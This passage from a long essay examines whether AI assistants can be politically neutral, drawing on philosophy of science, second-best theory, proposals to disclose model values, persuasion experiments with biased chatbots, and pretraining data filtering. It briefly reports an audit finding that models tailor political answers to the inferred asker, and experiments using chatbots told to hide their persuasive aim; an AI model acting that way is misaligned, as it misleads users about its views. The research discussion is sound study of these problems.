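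An overview of several views has the same problem, because someone must decide which views are "reasonable". Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls deliberately left the term vague. OpenAI refers instead to "significant" views and "reliable" sources, which also require judgement. The resident who wants to abolish private renting may find that the assistant's list of reasonable options runs from a strict rent cap to no cap at all, which leaves out their view however carefully the listed options are balanced.

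Defenders have to concede that any usable procedure will be non-neutral towards the views it leaves out, since a list that excluded nothing would be endless. But they claim only a degree of neutrality, so they can still argue that an answer with three serious positions leaves out fewer people than an answer with one, and that the developer can apply the same test for inclusion to the left and the right.

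### The values it accepts

People who defend approximate neutrality acknowledge that it rests on values. Fisher and colleagues give moral reasons for it, namely that it respects people's autonomy and shows equal respect for different viewpoints. They also argue that it is hard to know which view is best and that reasonable people disagree. They allow that limited neutrality may be possible for people who accept that it is based on values such as tolerance. OpenAI says that it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom", and that what counts as helpful and safe is the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making". Its statement that slavery is wrong adds a commitment to basic rights.

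These values affect which technique a developer should use. If the goal of neutrality is to protect users' autonomy, an assistant should answer the question about rent caps fully and write a one-sided speech when a user asks for one, because refusing leaves the user with less to base a decision on. If the goal is to keep the peace among people who share an office chatbot, refusing looks better. Someone who cares most about equal respect might insist on giving everyone the same answer, even when a user would rather hear their own opinion repeated.

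## Neutrality as an ideal worth pursuing though unreachable

A developer that accepts approximate neutrality might aim only to halve the gap between the help its assistant gives to two campaigns. It might instead aim to close the gap completely, even though it expects to fail. Closing the gap would then be a regulative ideal, a goal that guides conduct although nobody can fully reach it.

The term goes back to Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that reason drives people to look for a cause behind every cause, as if they could one day have the complete series. Nobody will observe a complete series, so the idea gives no knowledge of the world. But it is a good rule for inquiry, because people who follow it never treat the latest cause as the final one. Kant called this the regulative use of an idea.

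Perfect accuracy in measurement is a plain example. Suppose a chemist's balance has a typical random error of 10 milligrams. Averaging $n$ weighings reduces the error to

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

milligrams, so 100 weighings bring it down to 1 and 10,000 to 0.1, but no number brings it to zero. A chemist who only needs to be within a milligram can stop at 100. A chemist who wants the true weight also has a reason to ask whether the balance is level, which no amount of averaging would reveal.

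The ideal of neutrality concerns what people should aim at, while approximate neutrality concerns how near they get. Someone who is nearly neutral may have no interest in getting closer, and someone may try to become more neutral while admitting that they are still far from it. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether neutrality is a good aim for scientists.

### Weber, Schurz and conditional advice

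The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic defence of value neutrality in 1917. He was arguing against professors who used the authority of science to promote social policies in their lectures. According to Schurz's summary in *Hypothetical value judgements*, Weber reasoned that value judgements come from a person's interests and outlook, and that neither logic nor observation can justify them. Scholars can therefore be objective only if they report facts and keep their own values clearly separate. Weber accepted that scholars have values and that these affect which problems they choose and which concepts they use.

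People who think some moral claims are as certain as facts will reject Weber's premise. But he could rely on a weaker premise, that knowing the facts doesn't make someone an authority on values. An economist might know exactly how a rent cap would affect construction and still have no special knowledge of how much it matters that a family can stay in its home.

Schurz makes Weber's separation more exact. He demands that whether the evidence justifies a finding not depend on any fundamental moral or political value. Scientists may still make hypothetical recommendations, of the form "if you want this, do that".

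Schurz sets conditions for such advice. The goal has to come from the people who will use the advice. The recommended means has to be necessary or the best available, because a means can achieve the goal and still be a bad choice, such as knocking a hole in the wall to let in fresh air. The expert also has to list the side effects, because people who hear only about the benefits may agree to a goal they would otherwise give up.

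Schurz's example is Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina. In December 2020 it declared a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary" from a scientific point of view. No fact about a virus entails that a lockdown is necessary, because people disagree about how much freedom to give up for a given gain in health. In November 2021 the academy set out two options, a strict lockdown for everyone or restrictions only for the unvaccinated. Schurz counts this as remarkable progress, since citizens could now reject the academy's preferred option without rejecting its science.

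He applies the same method to earthquake warnings. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six earthquake experts and an official to prison because, in the judges' view, they had given the all-clear in L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake that killed more than 300 people. The experts won their appeal in 2014. Schurz thinks scientists should never give a flat all-clear in such a case. If $p$ is the probability of a serious earthquake, $C_h$ the harm of being at home when it comes and $C_l$ the cost of leaving, a resident should leave when

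$$\frac{C_h}{C_l} > \frac{1}{p}.$$

When the risk rises from 0.5% to 1%, the right-hand side falls from 200 to 100. A mother who puts her own ratio at 150 should now leave with her children, while a farmer who has livestock to look after and puts the ratio at 50 should stay. Jeffrey's scientists would report only $p$, but Schurz wants the experts to explain the rule as well.

Schurz thinks science can achieve the neutrality he demands. His case rests on two premises: facts alone never entail values, and no science of values can establish fundamental ones, because the basic principles of ethical theories are either nearly empty or highly controversial. He also demands a weaker form of neutrality, which is easier to achieve. But someone still has to choose which goals and side effects the advice covers. The academy offered two options, a lockdown or restrictions on the unvaccinated, which left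 out the preference of any German who wanted neither.

### The bias paradox

In *Cutting Off the Branch on Which We Are Sitting?*, van den Berg and Jeong (2022) argue that critics of neutrality rely on it themselves, much as Nagel argued about objectivity. Many of these critics have shown that mainstream research was racist or sexist, and this criticism treats impartiality as the standard. But if no knowledge can be neutral, it's unclear why anyone should prefer the critics' own findings. Van den Berg and Jeong call this the bias paradox.

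Some critics of neutrality argue that oppressed groups know better than others, for example because they have to understand both their own world and that of the people in charge. Van den Berg and Jeong find every version of this argument seriously flawed. They conclude that neutrality is the more democratic principle, since its methods, such as random sampling and replication, apply equally to everyone.

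Van Bouwel argues in *Questioning the ideal of value neutrality* that complaints about partiality need not presuppose an impartial standard, because "partial" can mean incomplete as well as one-sided. For example, geneticists, neurobiologists and researchers who study social environments all investigate aggression, but they define it differently and look at different causes. Van Bouwel, following Longino, thinks these approaches often can't be combined into one. The remedy for an incomplete approach is to add others and have researchers criticise each other's approaches, none of which has to be impartial.

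This argument works for incompleteness but is less convincing for one-sidedness. If a drug company leaves out its bad results, a rival that leaves out different ones hasn't solved the problem. Schurz makes the similar point that people who welcome moral and political values in science have to explain why a drug company's values don't belong there too.

Van Bouwel's mutual criticism also needs rules that apply to everyone. He takes them from Longino, who requires places for criticism, a willingness to respond to it, public standards and a rough equality of intellectual authority. Van Bouwel accepts that "neutrality" can mean a process that gives no set of values priority, and that Longino could be read as favouring this. He and his opponents therefore agree on much of procedural neutrality, but disagree about whether researchers should also try to remove the influence of values from their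 results.

### Sisyphean science

Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, grant that science can't be free of moral and political values, and even that it might be worse if it were. But they still think scientists should act as if science should be value-free. They reject acting as if science already *is* value-free, which they consider a harmful pretence.

They measure progress by what they call bifurcation points. These are places in a chain of reasoning where two sets of values that people actually hold would lead from the same evidence to incompatible conclusions. Their argument goes roughly like this:

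1. Other things being equal, fewer bifurcation points are better. Findings become more reliable, experts have less chance to slip their own values into public policy, and the public has more reason to trust science.
2. Researchers can remove some of them. They can assign patients to treatments at random, or collect more evidence until it satisfies both the cautious and the bold.
3. Removing others would cost too much money, harm the people in a trial, or make the conclusions too vague to act on. The best reachable state has as few bifurcation points as these limits allow.
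4. Nobody can recognise that state in advance, and new methods keep moving it. Before Ronald Fisher introduced randomised experiments, scientists could hardly conceive of some of the biases that randomisation removes.
5. Scientists should therefore aim at removing every bifurcation point and stop only where the limits force them to.

Menon and Stegenga use buried treasure to illustrate how an unreachable ideal can be worth pursuing. The treasure lies in a featureless desert, at the reachable point closest to a giant red rock. The rock is full of snakes, and a crevasse surrounds it, so you can't get there and wouldn't want to. But the best way to find the treasure is to walk towards the rock until you can get no closer.

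The argument is also a reply to the objection that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Even if world peace is impossible, people can disarm and settle conflicts, and they have a duty to do so.

The ideal of value-free science is much narrower than complete neutrality. It leaves scientists free to choose their terms and decide which evidence to highlight. For example, an economist who measures absolute poverty and another who measures relative poverty don't contradict each other if each makes clear which they mean. By this standard, an AI assistant could open every answer about rent caps with the landlords' case and call the caps "price controls", as long as its factual conclusions didn't depend on anyone's values. Applying the argument for this ideal to language models therefore requires extending it to framing, where answers may differ without reaching incompatible conclusions.

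### When getting closer makes things worse

In the treasure story, the best reachable place is by assumption the one nearest the rock. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that this assumption often fails in economic policy. If an ideal outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even if it is still possible. Economists call this the theory of the second best.

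Here is how it could work for neutrality. A city publishes a printed guide to a vote on rent caps. Its choice of evidence favours tenants by 3 points and its wording favours landlords by 3. If the two slants simply add up, a reader who takes in the whole guide gets

$$+3 + (-3) = 0.$$

An editor notices the slanted wording and corrects it. This removes one of the guide's two slants but raises its overall slant from 0 to +3. Correcting the wording only partly, to −2, would also have made the guide worse, with an overall slant of +1. In general, if the slant in the evidence is fixed at $a$, the best slant for the wording is $-a$, not zero.

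The problem also arises outside economics. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) extends the theorem to the abstract principles that people think institutions should follow. In a well-known response to the problem, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that, in quite general circumstances, meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is still the best policy when neither the ideal nor the second best is achievable. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) rejects this argument on the grounds that the effect of any single change depends on the situation in which someone makes it.

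But the theorem doesn't show that ideals are bad targets. *Assessing ideal theories* (Wiens, 2016) argues that the theorem poses no compelling general challenge to the view that reformers should aim at the features of an ideally just society. Reformers still have to investigate causes before deciding what to change. For the city's guide, that would mean finding out how the evidence and the wording together affect readers.

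The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes when moving closer to an ideal is safe. If we describe each situation by the features that matter in themselves, and more of each good feature is always better, he suggests that the best achievable situation is plausibly also the one closest to the ideal. In the guide, the slant of the wording matters mainly for its effect on the reader's overall impression. If the editor wants zero slant in that overall impression, correcting the wording moved the guide away from the ideal. The editor mistakenly aimed for zero slant in each part separately.

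Slants also cancel only for people who see both. A voter who reads only the headings gets the wording's slant of −3 and none of the evidence. If half the readers do this, the uncorrected guide has an average slant of 1.5 points towards landlords, and correcting only the wording changes this to 1.5 points towards tenants. The editor can avoid both by correcting the evidence and the wording together. When slants affect separate questions, such as rent and parking, they usually don't cancel, so each correction is an improvement.

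### Hidden values

Another objection is that people who aim at neutrality end up hiding values that the public should debate. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) discusses risk assessment, where experts estimate how dangerous something is and officials then decide what to do. The value-free ideal is meant to reconcile experts' authority with democracy by leaving the facts to the experts and the controversial values to the officials. The article calls the ideal self-defeating in this role. Scientists and policymakers have kept up a "façade" of value freedom by pretending that only officials have to consider the consequences of error. If the experts' estimates reflect a judgement about which mistakes are worse, voters can't object to that judgement, because nobody has told them about it.

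In Van Bouwel's example from economics, feminist, Marxist and Austrian economists state their values openly. Mainstream economists present their own approach as value-neutral and dismiss these rivals as unscientific, so they see no need to answer the rivals' criticisms. Van Bouwel also thinks the ideal of neutrality raises expectations that science can't meet. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people concluded from changing advice on masks and widely varying forecasts of deaths that scientists didn't know what they were talking about.

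History gives some support to both sides. Elliott writes in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that people have promoted value freedom for very different reasons, including to protect science from states and churches and to conceal the social side of science.

Defenders can reply that these harms come from claiming to be neutral, and Menon and Stegenga's version of the ideal rules out false claims. Scientists have to find the influence of values before they can remove it, and people with different values are often the best at finding it. Until the 1970s, men dominated the study of primates, and their assumptions led to mistaken theories about social hierarchies and females' reproductive strategies. Feminist scientists helped expose the errors. Menon and Stegenga compare this to fighting fire with fire.

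Critics describe the same episode as replacing sexist values with better ones. One test is whether a primatologist who rejects feminism can look at the same observations and accept the new theories. If so, the conclusion no longer depends on feminist values, whatever led people to it. If only feminists can accept the theories, the critics are right.

Open procedures can also expose values without requiring anyone to change their own. Drug companies used to be able to run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. Researchers now often have to register a trial before it starts, so outsiders can see when results are missing. People who disagree about whether the profit motive is good for medicine can all use the register.

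This reply assumes that people who aim at neutrality will keep looking for their own failures, but the economists Van Bouwel discusses seem to have stopped. Which of these happens more often is an empirical question, and both sides argue about it mainly from selected cases.

### Brown's survey of the defences

In *For Values in Science*, Brown reviews defences of the value-free ideal published since 2013 and concludes that none succeeds. He reports a near consensus against the ideal among philosophers who specialise in the subject. Sikorski, who defends the ideal, lists several researchers who have recently viewed it more favourably. Brown accepts that an ideal can be worth pursuing even if nobody can reach it. He objects to this one mainly because of Douglas's argument from inductive risk, which he takes to show that scientists sometimes *ought* to use moral values in their reasoning. He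 thinks that a successful defence must find a flaw in that argument, and that most defenders don't engage with its best version.

Some defenders of neutrality argue from democracy that no group's values should have undue influence on laws everyone must obey, and that values hidden in the facts behind a law do have undue influence. Brown doubts both premises, because some values have a legitimate place in such decisions, including those democracy depends on, and not every influence is undue. He still treats the argument as a good reason to be careful about which values scientists use.

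Other defenders call the ideal purely epistemic, meaning it describes what would be best if only knowledge mattered. Brown replies that scientists also have duties to other people, so they need an ideal for deciding what to do all things considered.

Brown considers Menon and Stegenga's defence of value freedom one of the best but disputes its evidence. One of their examples of values damaging science is Trofim Lysenko, whose rejection of Mendelian genetics was a disaster for Soviet biology. Brown blames Stalin's repression of dissent more than the influence of values as such. He also cites research that casts doubt on the claim that public trust depends on value freedom.

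His more serious objection is that their advice undermines itself. Scientists shouldn't always reduce the influence of values, since doing so can be expensive, unethical or unhelpful. They have to decide case by case, and each decision requires a value judgement.

Menon and Stegenga anticipate this and answer that such judgements limit an inquiry without determining what the evidence shows. Two researchers can disagree about whether a larger trial is worth the money and still interpret the smaller trial's results the same way. All goals have limits like this. A sprinter who refuses to take drugs still aims to run as fast as she can.

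That seems a good answer to the charge of self-contradiction, but it doesn't help once the trial is over and the evidence falls between two people's standards of proof. Brown says the scientist should then weigh the possible harms openly. Menon and Stegenga say the scientist should look for more evidence, or for a conclusion both people can accept, such as "the drug is safe enough if you value this, but not if you value that". Their advice is more attractive when a decision can wait, because the scientist doesn't have to choose for others, but Brown's is hard to avoid when a disease is spreading and officials need one answer by the evening.

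### Where the ideal helps and where it harms

The same aim can therefore have opposite results in different institutions. Suppose the city sends drafts of its guide to both campaigns, publishes their objections and tests the whole text on readers before printing it. Aiming at zero slant then gives the staff a reason to keep looking for what they have missed. If correcting one slant exposes another, the test will probably catch it. They can stop when further changes would make the guide too vague to use.

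Now suppose a single office writes the guide in private, prints "neutral information" on the cover and dismisses complaints as political. Its staff may be just as sincere, but they can't tell whether their corrections improve the guide or make it worse, and the label discourages readers from looking for the slant that remains.

Aiming for neutrality is more useful on questions where people disagree more. A leaflet on fire safety reflects values too, such as keeping people alive, but nearly everyone shares them, so trying to remove them would achieve little. In a guide to a close vote on rents, any slant helps a side that a large part of the city opposes. Correcting the guide can also do more damage, though, if the staff don't check how each change affects the whole guide.

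## The case for declaring values instead of claiming neutrality

Some writers on AI argue that every assistant depends on value judgements, so a developer should state its values, defend them and stop calling its product neutral. Similarly, an office that labels its guide to a rent vote "neutral information" could instead print who wrote the guide, what they care about and which way earlier editions leaned.

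Murray-Rust and colleagues hold that every model speaks from some standpoint. They give the main reason for declaring it, which is that "a position can be contested while a view from nowhere cannot". They also think that a show of neutrality adds to people's excessive trust in models.

The impossibility of complete neutrality does not by itself imply that developers should declare their values. A developer's claim to complete neutrality is false, but a claim that its assistant is more even-handed than last year's may well be true. Someone who wants developers to declare their values also has to show that users or critics benefit from knowing them, which is partly an empirical question.

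### Disclosure, commitment and choice

The proposal comes in three versions, which ask different things of a developer.

The most modest way to declare values is to disclose the standpoint behind a model. Ludovico Giacomo Conti and Peter Seele proposed an "AI Positionality Statement" in 2025. As Murray-Rust and colleagues describe it, programmers would state their own assumptions and political biases and tell users which remaining biases might skew the results. Social scientists already publish such statements about themselves. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", which also discloses bias but concentrates on the model's measured leanings.

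Openly committing to named values goes further than disclosing a slant, which a developer may regret. The developer says that the model ought to behave this way and gives reasons. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention the Māori language models of Te Hiku Media, whose training text the Māori community governs as its own treasure, and GPT-NL, whose makers chose its training data to reflect a European viewpoint. Commitment also opens the developer to criticism, because others can ask it to justify the value and can point out when the model departs from it.

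The third version is a range of openly different models for users to choose from. Fisher and colleagues trace the idea to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in a 1919 Supreme Court case that the best ideas win through competition. In 2025, they thought such a range did not yet exist because most models leaned liberal. They suggest that governments promote competition and transparency, and that companies adopt a voluntary code like those of journalists. They warn that the US Constitution limits what the government can require, since the Supreme Court treats companies' content moderation decisions as protected speech. People can also choose a model by its leanings only if someone publishes them.

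### What a useful disclosure would contain

In Fisher and colleagues' mock-up of their label, the user picks a country and a language, and the label shows where the model falls on several scales running from left to right. This is easy to read, but a tenant can't tell from "left of centre on economics" what an answer about rent caps might have left out.

Murray-Rust and colleagues find that developers do publish statements of how they intend their models to behave, though these tend towards claims of neutrality. Statements about the people involved mostly cover annotators and users, who have less power than the companies. Outsiders usually have to find out how a model actually behaves. A useful disclosure would fill that gap and keep the slant a developer chose apart from the slant it ended up with. For an imaginary assistant called Larch, it might read:

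> In October 2026, an outside laboratory tested Larch in English for users in the United States. In 200 overviews of rent caps, Larch put the case against them first 140 times and gave it 58% of the words. That share fell to 49% when users said they were tenants. We did not intend this lean. We suspect it comes from the news archives we licensed, and we aim to bring the share below 53% by March. We do intend Larch to put adults' freedom to choose ahead of protecting them from risks they understand. For example, it will help an experienced climber plan a route without ropes, after explaining the dangers. Our reasons are on the next page, with an address for objections. Businesses that build on Larch can change how it discusses housing. We have not tested Larch in Spanish or in conversations longer than ten messages.

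A reader can check most of this. The 53% target still reflects a judgement about how much space each side should get, but a critic who thinks 50% is the wrong benchmark now has a specific figure to dispute.

Deciding who should write the questions on the label is harder. Fisher and colleagues consider a government mandate, as with food labels in the United States, but a ruling party could use it to make developers report how strongly a model supports the country's leader. Civil society groups would be more independent, but they have less money and usually can't force companies to take part.

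### Whether disclosure protects users

An experiment often cited on this question gives little reason to expect that users will discount a slant once they know about it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each talk to one of three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, and the third was a neutral control. Nobody told the participants that their model might be biased.

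In one task, the participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget out of education and 2.7 out of welfare, and put the money into veterans' services and public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

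In the other task, participants learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. On topics that conservatives usually favour, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift towards the conservative side, compared with those who used the neutral one. On topics that liberals favour, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral model also moved both parties towards the liberal side. A developer could in good faith have sold the neutral model as unbiased, since it declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a standard political test.

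Afterwards, 54% of the people who had talked to a biased model said that it was probably or definitely biased. The researchers found no significant evidence that the model had influenced these people less than those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues later based their warning about labelled answers on this result, but it's fairly weak evidence against disclosure. Only about 100 people spotted the bias, and the researchers warn that the sample may have been too small to show a difference. They asked about bias at the end, so some people may have noticed it only after making up their minds. Noticing a bias is also different from being told about it in advance.

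Later experiments randomly assigned some participants to receive a warning before the conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any notice, and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label probably failed because it told participants nothing new, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its aim, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

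*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a similar reduction from much less information. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a short warning that developers or others can prompt models to persuade, and that models may present one side selectively, cut the change in people's attitudes by roughly half. In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the model would argue. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. The difference is not significant, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one. If this holds up, most of the detail in Larch's statement would do little to protect the person chatting and would mainly help reviewers, journalists and rival developers.

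A warning about bias can also make people resist claims they would do well to believe. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue truthfully for the consensus among academic economists with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with that consensus on issues such as the benefits of rent control. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28% and lowered the share who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. Democrats and Republicans read contradictory descriptions of the same model, yet the messages reduced persuasion in both parties. People evidently responded to the declared slant regardless of the real one, so a false declaration could reduce persuasion as much as a true one.

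Warnings may also fail altogether when the influence doesn't come through an argument. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and warning them before or after made no difference. Perhaps the suggestions were harder to argue with than a chatbot's claims because people read them as part of their own writing.

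Disclosure therefore seems to help in conversation, though perhaps half the effect remains. Applying this finding to ordinary assistants is an extrapolation, because the chatbots in the 2026 conversations were instructed to change people's minds, while an ordinary assistant that leans towards landlords is not. Its slant would probably move people less in one conversation, but a disclosure might also seem less alarming and be easier to ignore, especially after users have read it many times.

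### Unknown leanings and convenient admissions

A developer can't disclose values it doesn't know its model has. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) applies three common political tests to six leading models and argues that the scores may partly reflect a model's guess about who is asking, so a model that seems left-wing to a researcher might answer a farmer differently.

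This makes a single score on a label misleading, but a label can give results for several kinds of user, as Larch's does for tenants, and list what nobody has tested. The objection also counts against claims of neutrality, because a developer that doesn't know how its model leans can't know that the model is neutral. Commitment is less affected, since a company can know what it values before it knows how well its model reflects those values.

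Admitting a slant can also become a way of keeping it, as researchers' own positionality statements suggest. In *Disclosure without Engagement*, Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) reviewed every such statement at a leading conference on fairness in computing from 2018 to 2024. Some were thoughtful, but others listed the researchers' identities without discussing how these affected the work, and some used identity to excuse choices of method. They also worry that bare lists invite readers to guess at people's views from stereotypes. A label that lists the make-up of a model's development team could invite the same guesses.

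A developer might likewise write "Larch reflects its training data" and not correct the model's slant against rent caps. Defenders of disclosure can require developers to state whether each slant is deliberate and to give a date for correcting any that isn't. This would stop the vaguest excuses, but a company could still describe an embarrassing accidental slant as a value. Critics would then have to argue about whether the value is a good one, a debate that supporters of open commitment at least want.

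Companies may not volunteer these disclosures. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. A developer that discloses its model's values could also lose customers to a rival that claims to be neutral. Companies that do publish disclosures may describe their models misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

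### One assistant each

Having a range of models protects people only if somebody compares the models. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers.

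Supporters of a range of models can reply that few newspaper readers compare papers either, yet those readers still benefit when a rival paper exposes a mistake. The argument is weaker for a model's private answers, which no rival sees, unless researchers put the same questions to many models and publish the results.

The worse danger is that models and their audiences make each other more politically divided. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, 90% of it from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. On new questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. Some of that may be chance variation between training runs, but the average difference was in the expected political direction in every run. If people choose models by party and developers train on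 their users' feedback, each round of training could widen the political gap.

The 90% split was a deliberate stress test, and the researchers don't say that fragmentation is inevitable. In a smaller model, disagreement fell from 32% to 4% when both copies learned from the whole population's feedback. A developer with published values could also refuse to let users change them, which might make its model more stable than one that follows its users. People already sort themselves by party, though few developers publish their models' leanings. Openly partisan marketing would still probably speed up the sorting, and the defenders of a range have no experiment showing otherwise.

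### Declaring a slant and reducing it

Disclosure is compatible with approximate neutrality, and Fisher and colleagues count it among their eight techniques. If a slant would move users by $s$ points and disclosure removes a share $d$ of the effect, users still move by

$$s(1-d).$$

With $s$ at 12 and $d$ at one half, that leaves 6 points. Measuring a slant for the label is also the first step towards correcting it. If the developer then halves the slant, and its influence shrinks in proportion, 3 points remain.

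Commitment is also compatible with approximate neutrality when the named values are, for example, accuracy or equal help for both campaigns. It conflicts with approximate neutrality when the developer wants to keep the slant. A tenants' union that builds an assistant to argue for rent caps has no reason to reduce the assistant's slant, and its members have little to complain about because they chose it knowing its purpose. But many users of an assistant that comes installed on a phone, or that a city puts on its website, never chose it and may have no convenient alternative. Declaring a slant against their side warns them but gives them little remedy.

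## Whether pretraining text is a neutral starting point

Some people think a developer could remove any slant from an assistant by tuning it less, and so have no slant to declare. They reason that a base model mirrors what people wrote, so any slant in the finished assistant comes from later tuning.

There is some evidence that pretraining text is a neutral starting point. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) reports that base models scored near the centre on political orientation tests, and that models showed political preferences only after tuning. It concludes that pretraining "might not play a significant role" in giving models political preferences, but it calls the base models' results inconclusive.

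### A mirror of pages

Pretraining lowers a model's average prediction error over all the pieces of text in the corpus. Suppose that a share $f$ of the pages that bring up rent caps go on to praise them, and the rest criticise them. If the model gives praise a probability of $p$, its average penalty is

$$-f\log p-(1-f)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p=f$. So the model does best by matching how often each continuation appears. The formula takes no account of how many people hold a view or whether it is true.

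Suppose that 90 people hold view A and write one page each, while 10 people hold view B and write 30 pages each. That makes 90 pages for A and 300 for B, so a model that learned these pages perfectly would continue with B about 77% of the time, even though only 10% of the people hold that view. Similarly, a false claim repeated on 50 websites can outweigh a correction that appears on one.

A base model also tends to continue in the style of a prompt's opening words, whether they read like an encyclopedia or an angry forum post. It can therefore lean in several directions, and the weighting applies within each kind of text. Neuman's "view from everywhere" has the same difficulty.

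Suppose each of the 10 people wrote only one page, and each page appeared on 30 websites. View B would still have 77% of the raw text, but if engineers deleted the duplicates, it would have only 10 pages out of 100 and become the minority view. Engineers delete duplicates mainly to make training more efficient, but they can't avoid deciding whether a copy counts. They favour people whose writing spreads if they count every copy, and people who write many different texts if they count each text once.

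### What filters keep

Developers also discard most of the web before training. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for its 2020 model GPT-3. The filter's examples of good writing were books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit.

The researchers ran their version on articles from American high school newspapers. Larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each factor had a modest effect. For example, a doubling of local home values went with a one-percentage-point increase in a school's average score. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, but they added up to large gaps between rich city schools and poor rural ones.

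The filter's scores had little to do with accuracy, since articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. Students' opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that there is "no truly general-purpose corpus", because the right choice of text depends on what a model is for.

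Other developers used lists of banned words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines what such a list removed from C4, a collection of web text. The list removed more than C4's makers intended. Only 31% of a sample of removed documents fell into groups that were largely sexual, and the rest included pages on medicine, science and law. The list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model labelled African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it labelled white-aligned English. But many individual removals were correct. Of the removed documents that mentioned "gay", the researchers judged only 36% to be non-offensive or non-sexual.

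Filtering has since become more elaborate. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, describes a process that started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about spam, adult content, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, all in English, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality. Its examples of good text were simple explanations from a Reddit forum and collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, so a page scored well partly by resembling a helpful answer.

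The engineers divided the pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. One example of their sampling leaves out the worst 40% of pages and uses the best 5% seven times. To set the topic mixture, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and predicted which mixture would do best on tests of skills such as maths, coding and answering questions. This greatly increased the share of science and software. Emphasising different tests produced different mixtures. They chose the mixture for test scores, not its politics, but they still decided which subjects the model would be trained on most.

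The final stages of Olmo 3's base training also included examples of following instructions. The base model had therefore already learned from the kind of material that people who see base models as neutral reflections of human writing blame for slant in later tuning.

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes another model whose developers scored pages for their suitability for primary and grade school education. In a late phase of training, they kept only the top 35%. A sound lesson on fractions would score well, while a tenant's account of an eviction might not.

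Scores like these partly measure style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the same information. Average scores rose on all three "educational" classifiers they tried, and about 5% to 7% of the pages went from failing to passing, depending on the classifier. These figures are approximate because the rewriting model may have changed some content by mistake.

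Engineers can define their target more narrowly than "quality", but they still have to decide that educational pages, say, should count for more than funny ones. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) calls "text quality" "inherently ambiguous without further specification". It describes classifiers built for educational, scientific and offensive text because models labelled general quality inconsistently.

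Filters often flag sentences that people would keep. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list of sexual words behind C4's filter flagged 77% of those about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a larger share of the sentences about cisgender people, but the gap was smaller. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had picked many cases on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure may be lower for ordinary web text.

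### Which way the text leans

A filter can favour city schools or encyclopedic prose without favouring a political side. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured political leanings in the training text. They chose three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, because their pretraining collections don't overlap. Their 2026 revision covers about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, excluding those devoted to code and maths. Two language models labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

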